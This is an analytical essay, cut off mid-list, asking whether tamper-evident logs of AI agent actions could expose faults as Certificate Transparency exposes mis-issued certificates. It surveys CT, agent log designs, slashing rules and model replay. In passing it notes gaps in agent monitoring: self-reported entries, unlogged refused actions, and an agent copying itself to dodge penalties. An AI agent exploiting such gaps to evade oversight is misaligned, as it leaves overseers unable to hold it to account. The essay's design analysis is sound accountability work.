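# Whether AI agent actions have a checkable equivalent of certificate mis-issuance

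## What is a transparency log, and what would one record about an AI agent?

A transparency log is a public record that is only added to. Anyone with the right software can detect an attempt to change or remove an old entry. The best-known logs hold web certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. These logs are part of Certificate Transparency (CT), a system that Google engineers started to expose mis-issuance, which means issuing a certificate without the domain owner's authorisation or against the issuing rules.

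All the major browsers now support Certificate Transparency (CT). In 2026, developers proposed similar logs for AI agents, programs that send emails, edit files and run code on somebody's behalf. The mathematics carries over without much trouble, but it is less clear that the rest does. Somebody can check whether a certificate was wrongly issued, but it is not obvious that anyone can check whether an agent was wrong to send an email.

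### Certificates and the authorities that sign them

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must verify that the encryption key at the other end belongs to the bank, because encryption doesn't protect the customer if the key belongs to an eavesdropper. A certificate, signed by a certificate authority (CA), binds a public key to a domain name, much as a passport binds a photograph to a name (a comparison from Transparency.dev, a community site for CT and related logs). Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to publish a random value in the domain's public address records. Each browser has a list of root CAs that its maker trusts, and it accepts any certificate whose chain of signatures leads back to one of them.

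There are hundreds of root CAs, and each is a single point of failure, as Treitz (2026) notes in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. A CA that had never done business with the bank could still sign a certificate for the bank's domain, and browsers would accept it. An attacker who hacked one careless CA could impersonate any site. The victim's traffic would still be encrypted, but the attacker could read it. The bank had no dependable way to learn that the certificate had been issued. Before CT, outside auditors did inspect CAs, but they tended to look at operating practices and past performance, and a long time could pass between a wrongful issuance and any response.

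### How Certificate Transparency works

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes the first version of CT, which is still the one in use. A finished certificate must include evidence that a log has accepted it, so the CA needs that evidence before it can finish the certificate. To get it, the CA signs a precertificate, which contains everything the final certificate will contain plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it, and submits the precertificate to one or more logs. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate itself.

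The log's server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA copies the timestamps it receives into the final certificate and gives the certificate to the website's owner.

A transparency log relies on a data structure called a Merkle tree. The operator computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the entry changes. The operator then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash remains, which the operator signs. An inclusion proof shows that a given certificate is in the tree. The operator supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from the entry to the root, and the checker uses them to recompute the root. For a tree of a million entries, this proof needs only about twenty hashes. A consistency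 proof similarly shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, with no entries removed or changed.

A monitor downloads every new entry, checks that the tree is sound, and looks for certificates of interest. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* gives the example of a monitor that the university could run to periodically check every certificate for a name ending in mit.edu. Anyone can run a monitor, and some companies run them as a service for domain owners. A monitor has to fetch every entry because an ordinary log cannot prove that its search results are complete, so a search could miss a fraudulent certificate.

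CAs take part because Chrome rejects public certificates that haven't been logged. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from at least two logs, or three if the certificate lasts longer than 180 days, and the timestamps must come from at least two separate operators.

The browser checks the timestamps, though, not the tree. Treitz surveyed the major browsers and found none that requests an inclusion proof, partly because the request would reveal to the log which sites a person visits. A dishonest log operator can therefore equivocate, showing one tree to the monitors and another to the victim. Two conflicting signed roots prove the equivocation, but someone has to compare them. Treitz's formal analysis found that plain CT depends on an honest log, and that an extra check in Chrome, which tests a sample of timestamps from users who opt in, can remove that dependence.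 Google (2026) is experimenting with a new format in which a CA cannot issue a certificate without including it in a public tree.

### A false statement, perfectly logged

These mechanisms establish that a CA signed a particular certificate and that the record of it is intact, but not whether the CA should have signed it.

When the hacked CA's precertificate arrives, the log's software verifies that the signatures lead back to a recognised root, which keeps out spam and ties the entry to a particular issuer. It does not check with the bank, so the log accepts the fraudulent entry, timestamps it and adds it to the tree, and the entry's inclusion proofs are valid from then on. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not detect mis-issued certificates, and that a timestamp guarantees nothing about its certificate, since the owner may never have checked the log and the CA may have refused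 to revoke the certificate. Conversely, under Chrome's policy, a certificate with too few timestamps fails to load but does not count as mis-issued.

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* sorts the confusion out by listing what people might mean when they talk about verifying a log:

1. An entry is in the log.
2. The log has only grown since the last look.
3. Everyone sees the same entries.
4. The entries themselves contain no evidence of wrongdoing.

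The first three test the log's operator, and generic software can perform them whatever the entries are about. Chrome's monitor, as Acer (2025) describes it in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, does this kind of testing by checking that logs are available, that certificates are included and that the trees are consistent. The fourth needs someone who understands the entries. Transparency.dev warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs," and compares a log that nobody reads to a shop's security cameras that nobody watches. A theft goes unnoticed at the time, and the footage helps only after someone discovers that stock is missing.

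Who can make the fourth check depends on the log. The Go programming language has a log that pairs each version of a software module with a hash, and anyone can check that no version has two different hashes. The makers of a small computer, the USBArmory, log their firmware together with its source code, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare. Sigstore, a log of software signatures, is harder to check because a thief may have made a valid signature, and only the owner of the identity can tell. Certificates have the same problem, since only the domain owner knows what they authorised and the log doesn't contain that information.

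### What an agent does and what it promises

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by operating other software. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent provider is the company that builds or operates it. The agent works through tool calls. In a tool call, the model produces a structured request, such as an instruction to send an email with its recipient and text, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns a result. The trace is the record of these calls, their arguments and results, and any human approvals.

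Suppose a restaurant owner has an agent that reorders supplies. It looks up a wholesaler's prices, asks the owner for approval, orders forty kilos of flour, and then emails the wholesaler to say that the restaurant will take the same amount every month until June. The order and the email are both actions, but the email also contains a commitment, which is a promise about what the restaurant will do. A commitment can be wrong at two different times. It is wrong on the day the agent makes it if the owner never wanted a standing order. It can also go wrong later, for example if the flour arrives in April and the restaurant turns it away. A log entry from the day of the email can help establish the first fault, but establishing the second requires a record of what happened later.

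CT also involves commitments. By signing a timestamp, a log operator promises to include a certificate in the log by a deadline. Anyone who holds the timestamp and cannot get a matching inclusion proof after the deadline has caught the operator breaking that promise. A CA that signs a precertificate declares its intent to issue the certificate, and Laurie and colleagues treat that intent as binding, so mis-issuing the precertificate counts as mis-issuing the certificate. Both promises have a fixed form and only one possible meaning, unlike the promise about flour, which is a sentence in an email.

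### Two proposals for logging agents

Transparency logs can record more than certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a later design by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling that browsers have not adopted, describes logging as a general mechanism for any binary data "subject to some kind of inclusion criteria". Someone has to choose those criteria, and two designers of agent logs have chosen very different ones.

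*Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) proposes a new protocol for the agent traffic that now travels over HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol. A separate document, Hood's *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026), or AGTP-LOG, describes the log. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols, and its newest version, dated 26 May 2026, carried an expiry date of 27 November 2026. The log must accept five types of event: the creation and revocation of an agent's identity, and the agent's suspension, reinstatement and deprecation. Operators may register further types, but the required ones don't include emails, purchases or tool calls. The restaurant's log would show that the agent existed and was in good standing on the day it ordered the flour.

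Hood is most concerned with who writes the entries. The "governance platform" that issues an agent's identity also runs the log and signs every statement in it, so an agent cannot forge or omit its own history. But only the platform may submit entries, whereas anyone who finds a suspicious certificate can submit it to a CT log. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could register an agent that does not exist, refuse valid statements or backdate them. The draft leaves the formal specification of monitors to a future revision. It informally defines a monitor as a party that compares signed roots to catch a misbehaving operator, which covers the first three of Transparency.dev's checks but not the fourth.

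*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own hardware. Zhang built a program, PunkGo, to keep one. Each entry gives the actor, a target, some details, a time and one of four types: observe, create, mutate (change something that exists) or execute. PunkGo processes each action in seven steps. It checks that the target lies within the agent's permitted area, calculates the action's charge, reserves that amount from the agent's budget, checks the format of the details, settles the charge, appends the entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The owner can also require approval for certain actions, and the log then records both the request and the human's answer.

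When Zhang altered one of five stored entries without going through the program, the inclusion proof failed, which exposed the tampering. This protection takes under 1.3 milliseconds for a typical action. However, someone with full control of the machine could defeat it by rebuilding the whole tree, and on a personal computer there may be no second party with an old root to compare against the new one.

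For an execute action, the agent runs the command itself and then submits an exit code and hashes of the input and output to PunkGo. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right number of characters, but not that they correspond to anything. Zhang acknowledges that the program records what agents claim to have done, and compares this to CT, where logging a certificate does not guarantee that its contents are correct either. The comparison seems to me only partly right. A CT log contains the dangerous object itself, a signed certificate that whoever holds the matching key can use, whereas a PunkGo entry is a report about something that happened elsewhere, so a reader has to ask whether the report is true before asking whether the action was wrong.

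PunkGo's log also omits actions one would most want recorded, because PunkGo rejects any action outside the agent's permitted area without logging it. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent submitted twenty actions, five of which tried to change protected system targets, and the log recorded only the fifteen harmless ones. Zhang defends this choice by arguing that each attempt uses up budget, which discourages probing. But in the pipeline Zhang describes, the refusal comes at the first step, before any budget is deducted. Logging refusals is an optional extension.

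Suppose the restaurant owner keeps such a log and gives it to a monitor a month later. Every proof is valid. One entry records that the agent emailed the wholesaler, and the saved text of the email matches the hash. MIT's monitor can compare each certificate with the ones MIT requested. Comparing this log's entries with the agent's permitted area would not help, because every entry has already passed that check. That leaves open what the monitor would look for.

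## Why can a wrongly issued certificate be recognised as wrong?

MIT's monitor works because somebody at MIT knows which certificates the university requested. Google's engineers have written a guide to who knows what, and who depends on whom, in transparency logs.

### The Claimant Model

Designers of new logs used to start with CT and modify it. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth*, part of the documentation for Google's log software, warns that this is risky because a new system may involve different parties with different motives, which can undermine the security the designers hoped to copy. It recommends writing down who plays which role before building anything.

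Trillian's *Claimant Model* defines the roles. A claimant makes a claim, and a believer relies on that claim to do something it wouldn't do if the claim were false. The claimant puts the claim into a signed statement. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and reports false claims to an arbiter. In an everyday case, a bartender pours drinks because the customer has implicitly claimed that they will pay before leaving. Trillian fills in the roles for certificates like this:

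| Role | In the certificate system |
|---|---|
| Claimant | The CA |
| Claim | "I am authorised to certify this key for this domain" |
| Statement | The signed certificate |
| Believer | The browser |
| Verifier | The domain owner |
| Arbiter | The browser's maker |

transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* notes that anyone can act as the verifier for the Go module log, but for certificates the only possible verifier is the domain owner, according to Trillian.

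The browser therefore relies on a claim it cannot check. It could wait for the bank to confirm each certificate before connecting, which Trillian calls "verify before use", but users would not tolerate the delay. Browsers instead "trust but verify", connecting immediately and leaving the checking for later. This strategy is only sound if verifiers can discover every claim that browsers have relied on, which CT is meant to make possible.

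Trillian sets three requirements for a claim:

1. The claimant must sign the statement, so that nobody can alter it and the claimant cannot disown it.
2. A reader must be able to work out the claim from the statement without any additional context.
3. The claim must be falsifiable, meaning that someone could show it to be false.

Certificates meet the first requirement. They also meet the second, which concerns what the CA claimed, not whether the claim is true. The owner's knowledge of what it authorised is additional context, but it is needed only to check whether the claim is true. Anyone can read the CA's name, the key and the domain in a certificate and put them into the sentence in the table. The word "authorised" doesn't appear in the certificate. It comes from the issuing rules, which are the same for every public certificate, so a reader has to learn the convention only once and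 never has to ask what a particular CA meant.

The third requirement needs outside context. Google TrustFabric's *Clarify your verifiable system design*, a worksheet for log designers, describes how a domain owner would show the claim to be false by comparing the logged certificate with the certificates the owner generated. This comparison is a violation criterion, a test for whether a recorded act was wrong. The test checks the record against the ground truth, which here is the owner's knowledge of what it authorised.

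The comparison is easy because the CA makes a narrow claim, which doesn't cover whether the website is safe or its owner is honest. Trillian gives an example of a slightly broader claim, in which a claimant hands out an integer and says both that it is prime and that nobody else has received it. Anyone with a computer can test whether the number is prime, but to test whether anyone else has received it, a verifier would have to know every number the claimant has given out.

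The comparison also gives the same result whatever caused the false claim. Trillian lists software bugs, human error, greed, coercion, a rogue employee and stolen keys as possible causes. The bank can say that it never asked for the certificate without knowing which of them applies.

### What the proofs take for granted

Treitz, working with Robert Künnemann, turned this arrangement into a mathematical model and tested it with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and proves their absence where it can. Tamarin assumes that the attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. The property that everyone wants is authenticity, which says that a browser accepts a certificate only if the CA has already checked its contents against the ground truth. Slightly simplified, it reads:

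BrowserAccepts(CA, fields) at time j ⇒ GroundTruth(CA, fields) at some time i < j

Here "fields" stands for the certificate's contents, and the event GroundTruth means that an honest domain owner has provided evidence that those contents are correct. A certificate is rogue if no such event came before it.

A corrupt CA can sign whatever it likes, so authenticity fails, and Treitz looks for accountability instead. A protocol provides accountability for a property if, whenever that property is violated, it identifies every party whose departure from the rules caused the violation. It must never blame an innocent party, and if several parties could only have caused the violation together, it must blame them together.

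The first version of the model that passes relies on a trusted outsider instead of a log. The outsider checks certificates, for example by telephoning the website's owner and comparing fingerprints. Treitz proves that this outsider can always trace a rogue certificate to the right CA. The intermediate CA that signed the certificate is responsible, unless a root CA vouched for that intermediate without listing it in a public database, in which case the root CA is responsible. Nobody could run the web this way, because every browser would have to trust the outsider, who would have to be available at all times. CT gives the job to monitors, but it still needs something like the telephone call, because in the model the domain owner has to tell the monitor the ground truth.

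Certificate Transparency (CT) provides accountable authenticity if the monitor and the logs are honest. A dishonest log breaks this guarantee by hiding a rogue certificate from the monitor, which then cannot compare it with the ground truth, so nobody is blamed.

Chrome's sampling check closes this gap for the certificates it covers, because participating browsers send the certificates themselves to Google's monitor. If browsers report each certificate with probability p, and an attacker shows rogue certificates to n of them, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one per cent and n is 100, the chance is about 63 per cent.

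In an older proposal called gossiping, browsers would pass on only the log's signed root hashes. Treitz found that a monitor could then detect inconsistencies in the log but could not hold the CA accountable, because without the hidden certificate it could not tell whether that certificate was rogue or harmless. Who can be held accountable therefore depends on what the system reveals. Similarly, anyone who had only the hashes from PunkGo's log, and not the agent's emails, could detect that someone had altered the record but could not tell whether an email was wrong.

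These theorems assume a monitor that already knows the ground truth, and they apply only to certificates that somebody checks. In the model, a dishonest monitor can "sleep", meaning it receives a rogue certificate and does nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish it from a monitor that never received the certificate. Treitz shows that signed receipts from the monitor could expose a sleeper, but presents this as a demonstration, not a worked-out design. The model does not cover punishment.

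Treitz also makes a less conspicuous assumption, adding a rule that the telephoning outsider never contradicts itself. The later versions likewise treat the domain owner as a single party with a single answer. This is reasonable for a person with one website but can be false for a large company.

### Malformed, unauthorised and deceptive certificates

The engineers who worked on CT disagreed about how precisely mis-issuance could be defined. In a mailing-list exchange, Laurie (2014), in *Threat model outline, attack model*, wrote that the rules kept growing because people kept finding new ways to get certificates wrong. The rules also depended on context, and sometimes on contracts that outsiders could not see. Kent (2014), replying under the same title, questioned whether a standard for detecting mis-issuance was useful if nobody could define mis-issuance in a testable way. Usually only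 the parties to a contract could tell whether someone had broken it, whereas CT was meant to work across the whole internet.

*Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency* (Kent, 2018), a draft that later expired, bases its whole analysis on the distinction between syntactic and semantic mis-issuance. Kent proposed a test for each that could work everywhere. Anyone can check a certificate's syntax, and a monitor can detect semantic mis-issuance by comparing a logged certificate with reference certificates that the legitimate owner supplies.

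A malformed certificate fails the syntax test. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the common rules for CAs, did not allow website certificates issued before 15 March 2026 to last more than 398 days. If a certificate issued in 2025 lasts 400 days, anyone can prove the violation from its start and end dates. Since March 2025, CAs have had to run automated checks for technical errors, known as linting, before they sign a certificate.

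An unauthorised certificate can pass all of those checks. It may have the right format, a strong key, a valid signature and the correct domain name, because the attacker wants it to look exactly like a real one. Its only fault is that the domain's owner never agreed to it. In Kent's draft, the monitor therefore uses reference information from the owner to detect such certificates.

A certificate can be used to deceive people even when the CA's claim is true. Suppose a fraudster registers a domain that differs from a bank's by one letter. The fraudster controls that domain, so they pass the validation that the Baseline Requirements demand and get a certificate for it. Customers who misread the address may lose their savings over an encrypted connection. The CA's claim is still true, because the domain's owner authorised the certificate. That owner is the fraudster, who is also the one who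 could report mis-issuance.

The bank might well find this certificate by searching the logs for names similar to its own. It would then have good evidence of fraud, but not of mis-issuance.

Under the Baseline Requirements, the bank can still complain to the CA. A CA must generally revoke a certificate within five days of obtaining evidence that someone misused it. The same deadline applies when the CA learns that a wildcard certificate, which covers all the names directly under a domain, has been used for a "fraudulently misleading" name. In choosing the revocation date, the CA should consider how serious the alleged problem is, how many reports it has received, how revocation would affect other people and who is complaining. The rules suggest giving more weight to a police report of illegal activity than to a complaint from a customer who never received the goods they ordered. Weighing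 these factors takes judgement, so two honest CAs could reach different decisions.

Google TrustFabric's worksheet has a similar split in its main example, a phone manufacturer that logs its software updates:

- Anyone who can read the log can spot two updates with the same version number.
- Only the manufacturer can say whether it made an update with an unfamiliar hash.
- To find out whether an update contains malware, a security company has to analyse the software, which is slow manual work that doesn't cover every version.

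The phone manufacturer counts malware as a violation in its log and accepts that checking will be patchy. CT's definition of mis-issuance doesn't include deceptive websites, which is a large part of why it is so easy to apply. But this means a certificate can count as correctly issued and still help someone steal from a bank's customers.

Some breaches of the issuing rules can't be found by reading a log. In 2014, Laurie gave the example of a CA generating a website's private key for its customer, though Laurie wasn't sure whether the rules prohibited this. The current rules do prohibit it for website certificates, but the certificate looks the same whoever generated the key.

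### Certificates that nobody remembers ordering

Early in 2016, Facebook's monitoring tool found new certificates that the security team knew nothing about. Let's Encrypt, a CA, had issued them for several subdomains of fb.com. The Hacker News (2016) reported that the tool alerted the team within an hour. After a few hours of investigation, the team discovered that a hosting company had ordered the certificates for some small Facebook sites it managed. Another team at Facebook had given the company permission to use Let's Encrypt but had not told the security team. Facebook had the certificates revoked before they reached its live servers.

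It's hard to call these certificates unauthorised, since someone at Facebook had authorised them. But they failed when the security team ran the same comparison that TrustFabric describes, because part of the ground truth was in another department.

Whether a certificate was authorised depends mostly on what happened before it was issued, but the rules also let the holder approve an unexpected certificate afterwards. A CA must normally revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the holder reports that the original request was unauthorised and "does not retroactively grant authorization".

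This isn't a serious problem, because the CA's duty is to test whether the applicant controls the domain. Its guilt doesn't depend on what one department at Facebook had told another. The CA must record each test, make the records available to its auditor, and keep them for at least two years after the certificate expires. Since 15 July 2026 the records have had to include the information the CA was validating, such as the domain name, and the method it used.

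Suppose a company finds a certificate for its domain that a forgotten contractor ordered. If the CA's records show that the applicant placed the right random value in the domain's DNS records, the CA followed the rules, and the company needs to find out who still has access to its domain. If the records show no valid test, the CA broke the rules, even if the company later remembers the contractor and approves of the certificate. The company and the CA can use these records to settle their dispute, though the records may not show which employee approved the request.

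The owner doesn't automatically see these records. In Unmitigated Risk's *Towards Greater Accountability*, Ryan Hurst proposes that CAs publish them for cases where an owner finds a certificate that they "didn't directly request". The published record would give the time of the request and a fingerprint of the account key used to make it. It would also show which tests of control the CA used, whether checks from different places on the internet agreed, and what the CA found in the domain's CAA record, where an owner can list the CAs allowed to issue for it. The account fingerprint would probably have been the most useful item for Facebook, which could have compared it with its suppliers' accounts. Tim Hollebeek commented under the post that he had made almost the same proposal three or four years earlier, without success.

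CAs had been required to record which version of the Baseline Requirements they were following when they validated a domain. In *Discussion Period Begins*, Gable (2026) proposed dropping this requirement. Hurst objected in April 2026 that when CAs had made mistakes in the past, nobody could work out how many certificates were affected, and that the version number helped to narrow the search.

Gable replied that what matters is which rules a CA was required to follow, not which rules it believed it was following, and that the date and the validation method are enough to establish which rules applied. Version 2.1.6, for example, took effect in July 2025 and introduced a duty to check signatures on domains' address records, but the duty only began in March 2026. A CA that wrote "2.1.6" in its records in December 2025 would not have shown whether it was checking signatures. All 29 CAs that voted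 supported Gable's change (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC099*).

Hurst may be right that the version number would have helped clean up after a mistake. But neither of them thought a CA could excuse a bad certificate by showing that it had misunderstood the rules.

### The owner that didn't notice

The owner of an internet address knows which certificates it has permitted, but it still has to look for those it hasn't. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which Cloudflare failed to do so. Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up the locations of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina later said that they were internal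 tests and that someone had entered the wrong address.

All twelve certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs a service that warns its customers about wrongly issued certificates. Its own monitoring failed for three reasons. The system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It also filtered alerts so poorly that staff could not keep up with them, and because of that noise Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all of its domains.

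People outside Cloudflare were the first to notice the certificates for 1.1.1.1. Someone raised them on a public forum on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff mishandled two private reports before a message to a mailing list got their attention on 3 September. Youfu Zhang (2025) also listed the certificates publicly that day in *Incident Report* and called it "highly unlikely" that the applicants had demonstrated control of the address. An outsider could hardly be more definite about 1.1.1.1 itself, because only Cloudflare knew for certain that it had not agreed to the certificates.

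Most of the other names in the same certificates, such as test11.hr, were not registered to anyone, so there was no owner whose control Fina could have verified. If a CA is careless enough, an outsider can sometimes expose its failure without asking the owner.

Once Cloudflare confirmed the problem, it notified Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default. About nine hours later, Microsoft reported that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. But it called the detection lucky, because most of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out.

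Cloudflare's lapse is not unusual. According to Google TrustFabric, most domain owners don't monitor the logs, although some pay or rely on others to do it. A domain owner could still be called a natural monitor, a party that knows what is correct, can see the record and has its own reason to check it. A bank, for example, has reason to care about a forged certificate for its website because the forgery threatens its customers.

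Besides blocking a certificate, a browser's maker can demand a security audit, make the CA replace its signing keys, or remove the CA from the browser's list, which would destroy most of its business. These penalties make other CAs more careful, but they don't help a customer whom the forged certificate has already fooled. Trillian explains that publicity matters because a CA that deals with each victim in private might give in to pressure "just this one time". If all its certificates are public, it has to expect an investigation.

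TrustFabric puts the point strictly: if nobody actively verifies the entries, or if nothing happens after someone finds a bad one, then an entry's presence in a log gives no confidence in it. An agent log that is supposed to deter misconduct as CT does would need all of the following:

1. A narrow claim. A reader can tell from the signed record exactly what the claimant asserted, and the assertion could turn out to be false.
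2. A prior fact that settles it. The answer already existed when the claimant acted, and doesn't depend on how things turned out or on what the claimant was thinking.
3. A party who knows that fact and can give a consistent answer about it.
4. A way for that party to find the record, including records that the wrongdoer would prefer to hide and with enough of their content to make the comparison.
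5. A motive to look, strong enough to survive months of alerts about nothing.
6. An arbiter with a sanction, who will accept the report and can make the claimant regret the false claim.

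## Which agent faults can be proved from signed records alone?

Mis-issuance can be detected only by comparing a certificate with what the domain owner authorised. A few kinds of fault can be proved without knowing what was authorised, because the wrongdoer has signed all of the evidence.

### One room, two customers

Suppose the restaurant from the earlier example also hires out a private dining room, and an agent handles the bookings. On Monday the agent signs a message to a law firm: "We reserve the private room exclusively for you on 12 March, from 7 pm to 11 pm." On Wednesday it signs the same message to a couple planning an engagement party. Both signatures verify under the restaurant's public key.

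If the law firm and the couple compare messages, they can prove that the restaurant cannot keep both promises. A stranger can check the signatures and see that both messages promise the same room for the same hours, without knowing what the owner wanted or whether the cause was fraud or a software bug. In contrast, the stranger would have to take the domain owner's word that a certificate was unauthorised.

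If the promise were instead "We will use our best efforts to keep the private room free for you on 12 March," the agent could sign it for both customers without contradicting itself. The restaurant might still have kept its promise even if the law firm arrived to find the engagement party in the room. To show otherwise, the firm would need evidence of what efforts the restaurant made, which neither message contains.

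Even with the exclusive promise, two conflicting reservations don't prove a fault if the restaurant is free to cancel bookings. Suppose it cancelled the law firm's on Tuesday. Wednesday's message was then honest, but anyone holding only the two reservations would still see a contradiction. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026), a design for penalising contradictory records in supply chains, deals with a similar problem. If a supplier's records show the quality of some goods improving, the supplier may have lied, or the goods may have had an authorised treatment that the observer doesn't know about, so the system imposes no automatic penalty. The restaurant could remove the doubt by promising that each reservation stands until the customer signs a release. An innocent restaurant could then show the signed release to anyone.

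Cochinescu allows automatic penalties only when a party has signed two claims that cannot both be true, or when its own figures don't add up, as when a factory records more material coming out of a process than going in. If a sender records 90 crates and the receiver records 100, the records contradict each other but don't show who is wrong, so people outside the system have to decide.

The proof also shows only which key signed the contradictory reservations, not who used it. A thief who steals the restaurant's key can sign contradictory reservations in its name with genuine signatures. If an agent signs each reservation with a different key, no single key will have signed two that contradict each other. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials. Customers are therefore safer if the key belongs to the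 restaurant, which will probably still be around to be held responsible, than if it belongs to the agent.

### Penalties for double-signing

Some blockchains already take a participant's deposit when two signed messages prove a fault. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators put down deposits and vote on which version of a shared ledger is final. A validator who votes for two conflicting versions could help someone spend the same coins twice. In *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, Buterin and Griffith (2017) proposed two rules for Ethereum that make such votes punishable.

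In their design every hundredth block is a checkpoint, and checkpoints have heights 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source s, to a later one, the target t, and includes their heights h(s) and h(t). A validator must not sign two different votes if either of these is true:

1. h(t₁) = h(t₂)
2. h(s₁) < h(s₂) < h(t₂) < h(t₁)

The first rule bans two votes for the same target height. The second bans a vote that falls inside the span of another, so a validator who has voted from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 7 may not also vote from 4 to 5. Anyone who finds a forbidden pair of votes can submit it. The validator then loses the whole deposit, and the finder gets a small fee. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes a version in which the fee was 4 per cent of the deposit. Two conflicting checkpoints can't both become final unless validators with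 at least a third of all deposits break one of the rules.

Buterin and Griffith picked these rules partly because violations are easy to prove. An earlier design had two more rules, which required certain checkpoints to have already gathered enough votes. A judge would have needed to know the state of the chain at the time to apply them. Buterin and Griffith dropped those two rules, so a judge now needs only the two votes.

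The rules are also easy to obey. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) adapts them to a later protocol and proves that a validator who follows that protocol never breaks them. The restaurant could get much the same assurance by having ordinary software check a calendar before the agent signs anything. Since the offence is the signing itself, nobody has to show harm. If the restaurant's terms were written the same way, the law firm could complain as soon as it saw the couple's message, without waiting until 12 March.

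How big would the restaurant's deposit have to be? Cochinescu supposes that a liar gains g if nobody notices and loses the deposit S with probability p. If detection also cancels the gain, lying doesn't pay when

S > (1 − p)g / p

With a gain of £1,000 and an even chance of detection, any deposit above £1,000 is enough if the liar loses the gain when caught. But frauds often pay out before anyone detects them. If the liar keeps the money either way, the deposit must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection (g / p), which is £2,000. The restaurant should probably have to meet this higher requirement, since it may have spent the couple's payment by March.

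### Replaying a program's log

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way to prove a much wider range of faults, as long as the suspect is supposed to be running a known program. In its introductory example, which resembles the dining room, a server with 10 units of storage to lend grants 8 units to one client while another client still holds 5. Each grant looks correct to the client who receives it. The clients must pool their messages to discover that the server has lent 13 units when it has only 10.

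PeerReview does the pooling for the clients. Every computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, and each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. With every message, the computer sends a signed hash that commits it to everything in its log so far. The recipients forward these hashes to the computer's witnesses, which are other computers that check on it. If the server keeps different logs for the two clients, its signed hashes won't fit on a single chain, and the witnesses can prove that it cheated.

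The witnesses also fetch the log and check its contents. They start their own copy of the official program from a recent snapshot, feed in the recorded inputs, and compare the program's outputs with the recorded ones. Any difference proves that the computer departed from the program, and other computers can repeat the check. In one test on a shared email system, three computers tried to censor a stored item by reporting that it didn't exist. The witnesses exposed them after their first false answer.

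Nobody had to write a rule against denying the existence of stored items. The official program already defined correct behaviour.

### Replaying a language model

Replay works only if the program is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Even a conventional file system needed a 467-line patch before Haeberlen and colleagues could replay it.

Language models are harder to check because their answers can vary even when the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token (a word or fragment of a word). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds each result, so a different order can give a different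 total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large open model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers.

Engineers have found several ways around this. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) fixed the type of chip, the software versions and the order of the additions, and all 10,000 of their test runs matched exactly. No runs matched between two different types of chip. In their system, the operator puts down a deposit and loses it if a re-run gives a different output. Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences instead. When the checker uses the provider's random seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens match, and 300 tokens are enough to distinguish an honest provider from one running a heavily compressed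 model almost every time. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a proof that a response came, within set tolerances, from a particular model with certain hidden prompts. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the model's weights.

All of these methods test whether the provider ran the model it promised. Suppose the booking agent sends the law firm's guest list to the engaged couple. A perfect replay would reproduce that email word for word, so every check would pass. In PeerReview, a mismatch proves misconduct because the official program defines what the computer should have done. A language model has no such program, and although its developers can rerun the model, they don't claim that whatever it writes is correct. The replay would still be useful if the provider denied that its model had written the email.

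*AUDITA* (2026), a design for investigating accidents that involve several agents, also assumes that investigators can rerun the agents. But it finds an agent culpable only if the agent contributed to the accident and its own certified conduct breached a registered duty, which someone has to write.

### Three classes of fault

Eigen Labs, the company behind the blockchain system that EigenAI uses, had to work out which faults could fairly cost someone a deposit. Its whitepaper for the EIGEN token sorts faults by who can establish them:

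1. **Anyone can prove the fault mathematically.** Double-signing is an example. So is certifying the wrong output of a deterministic program.
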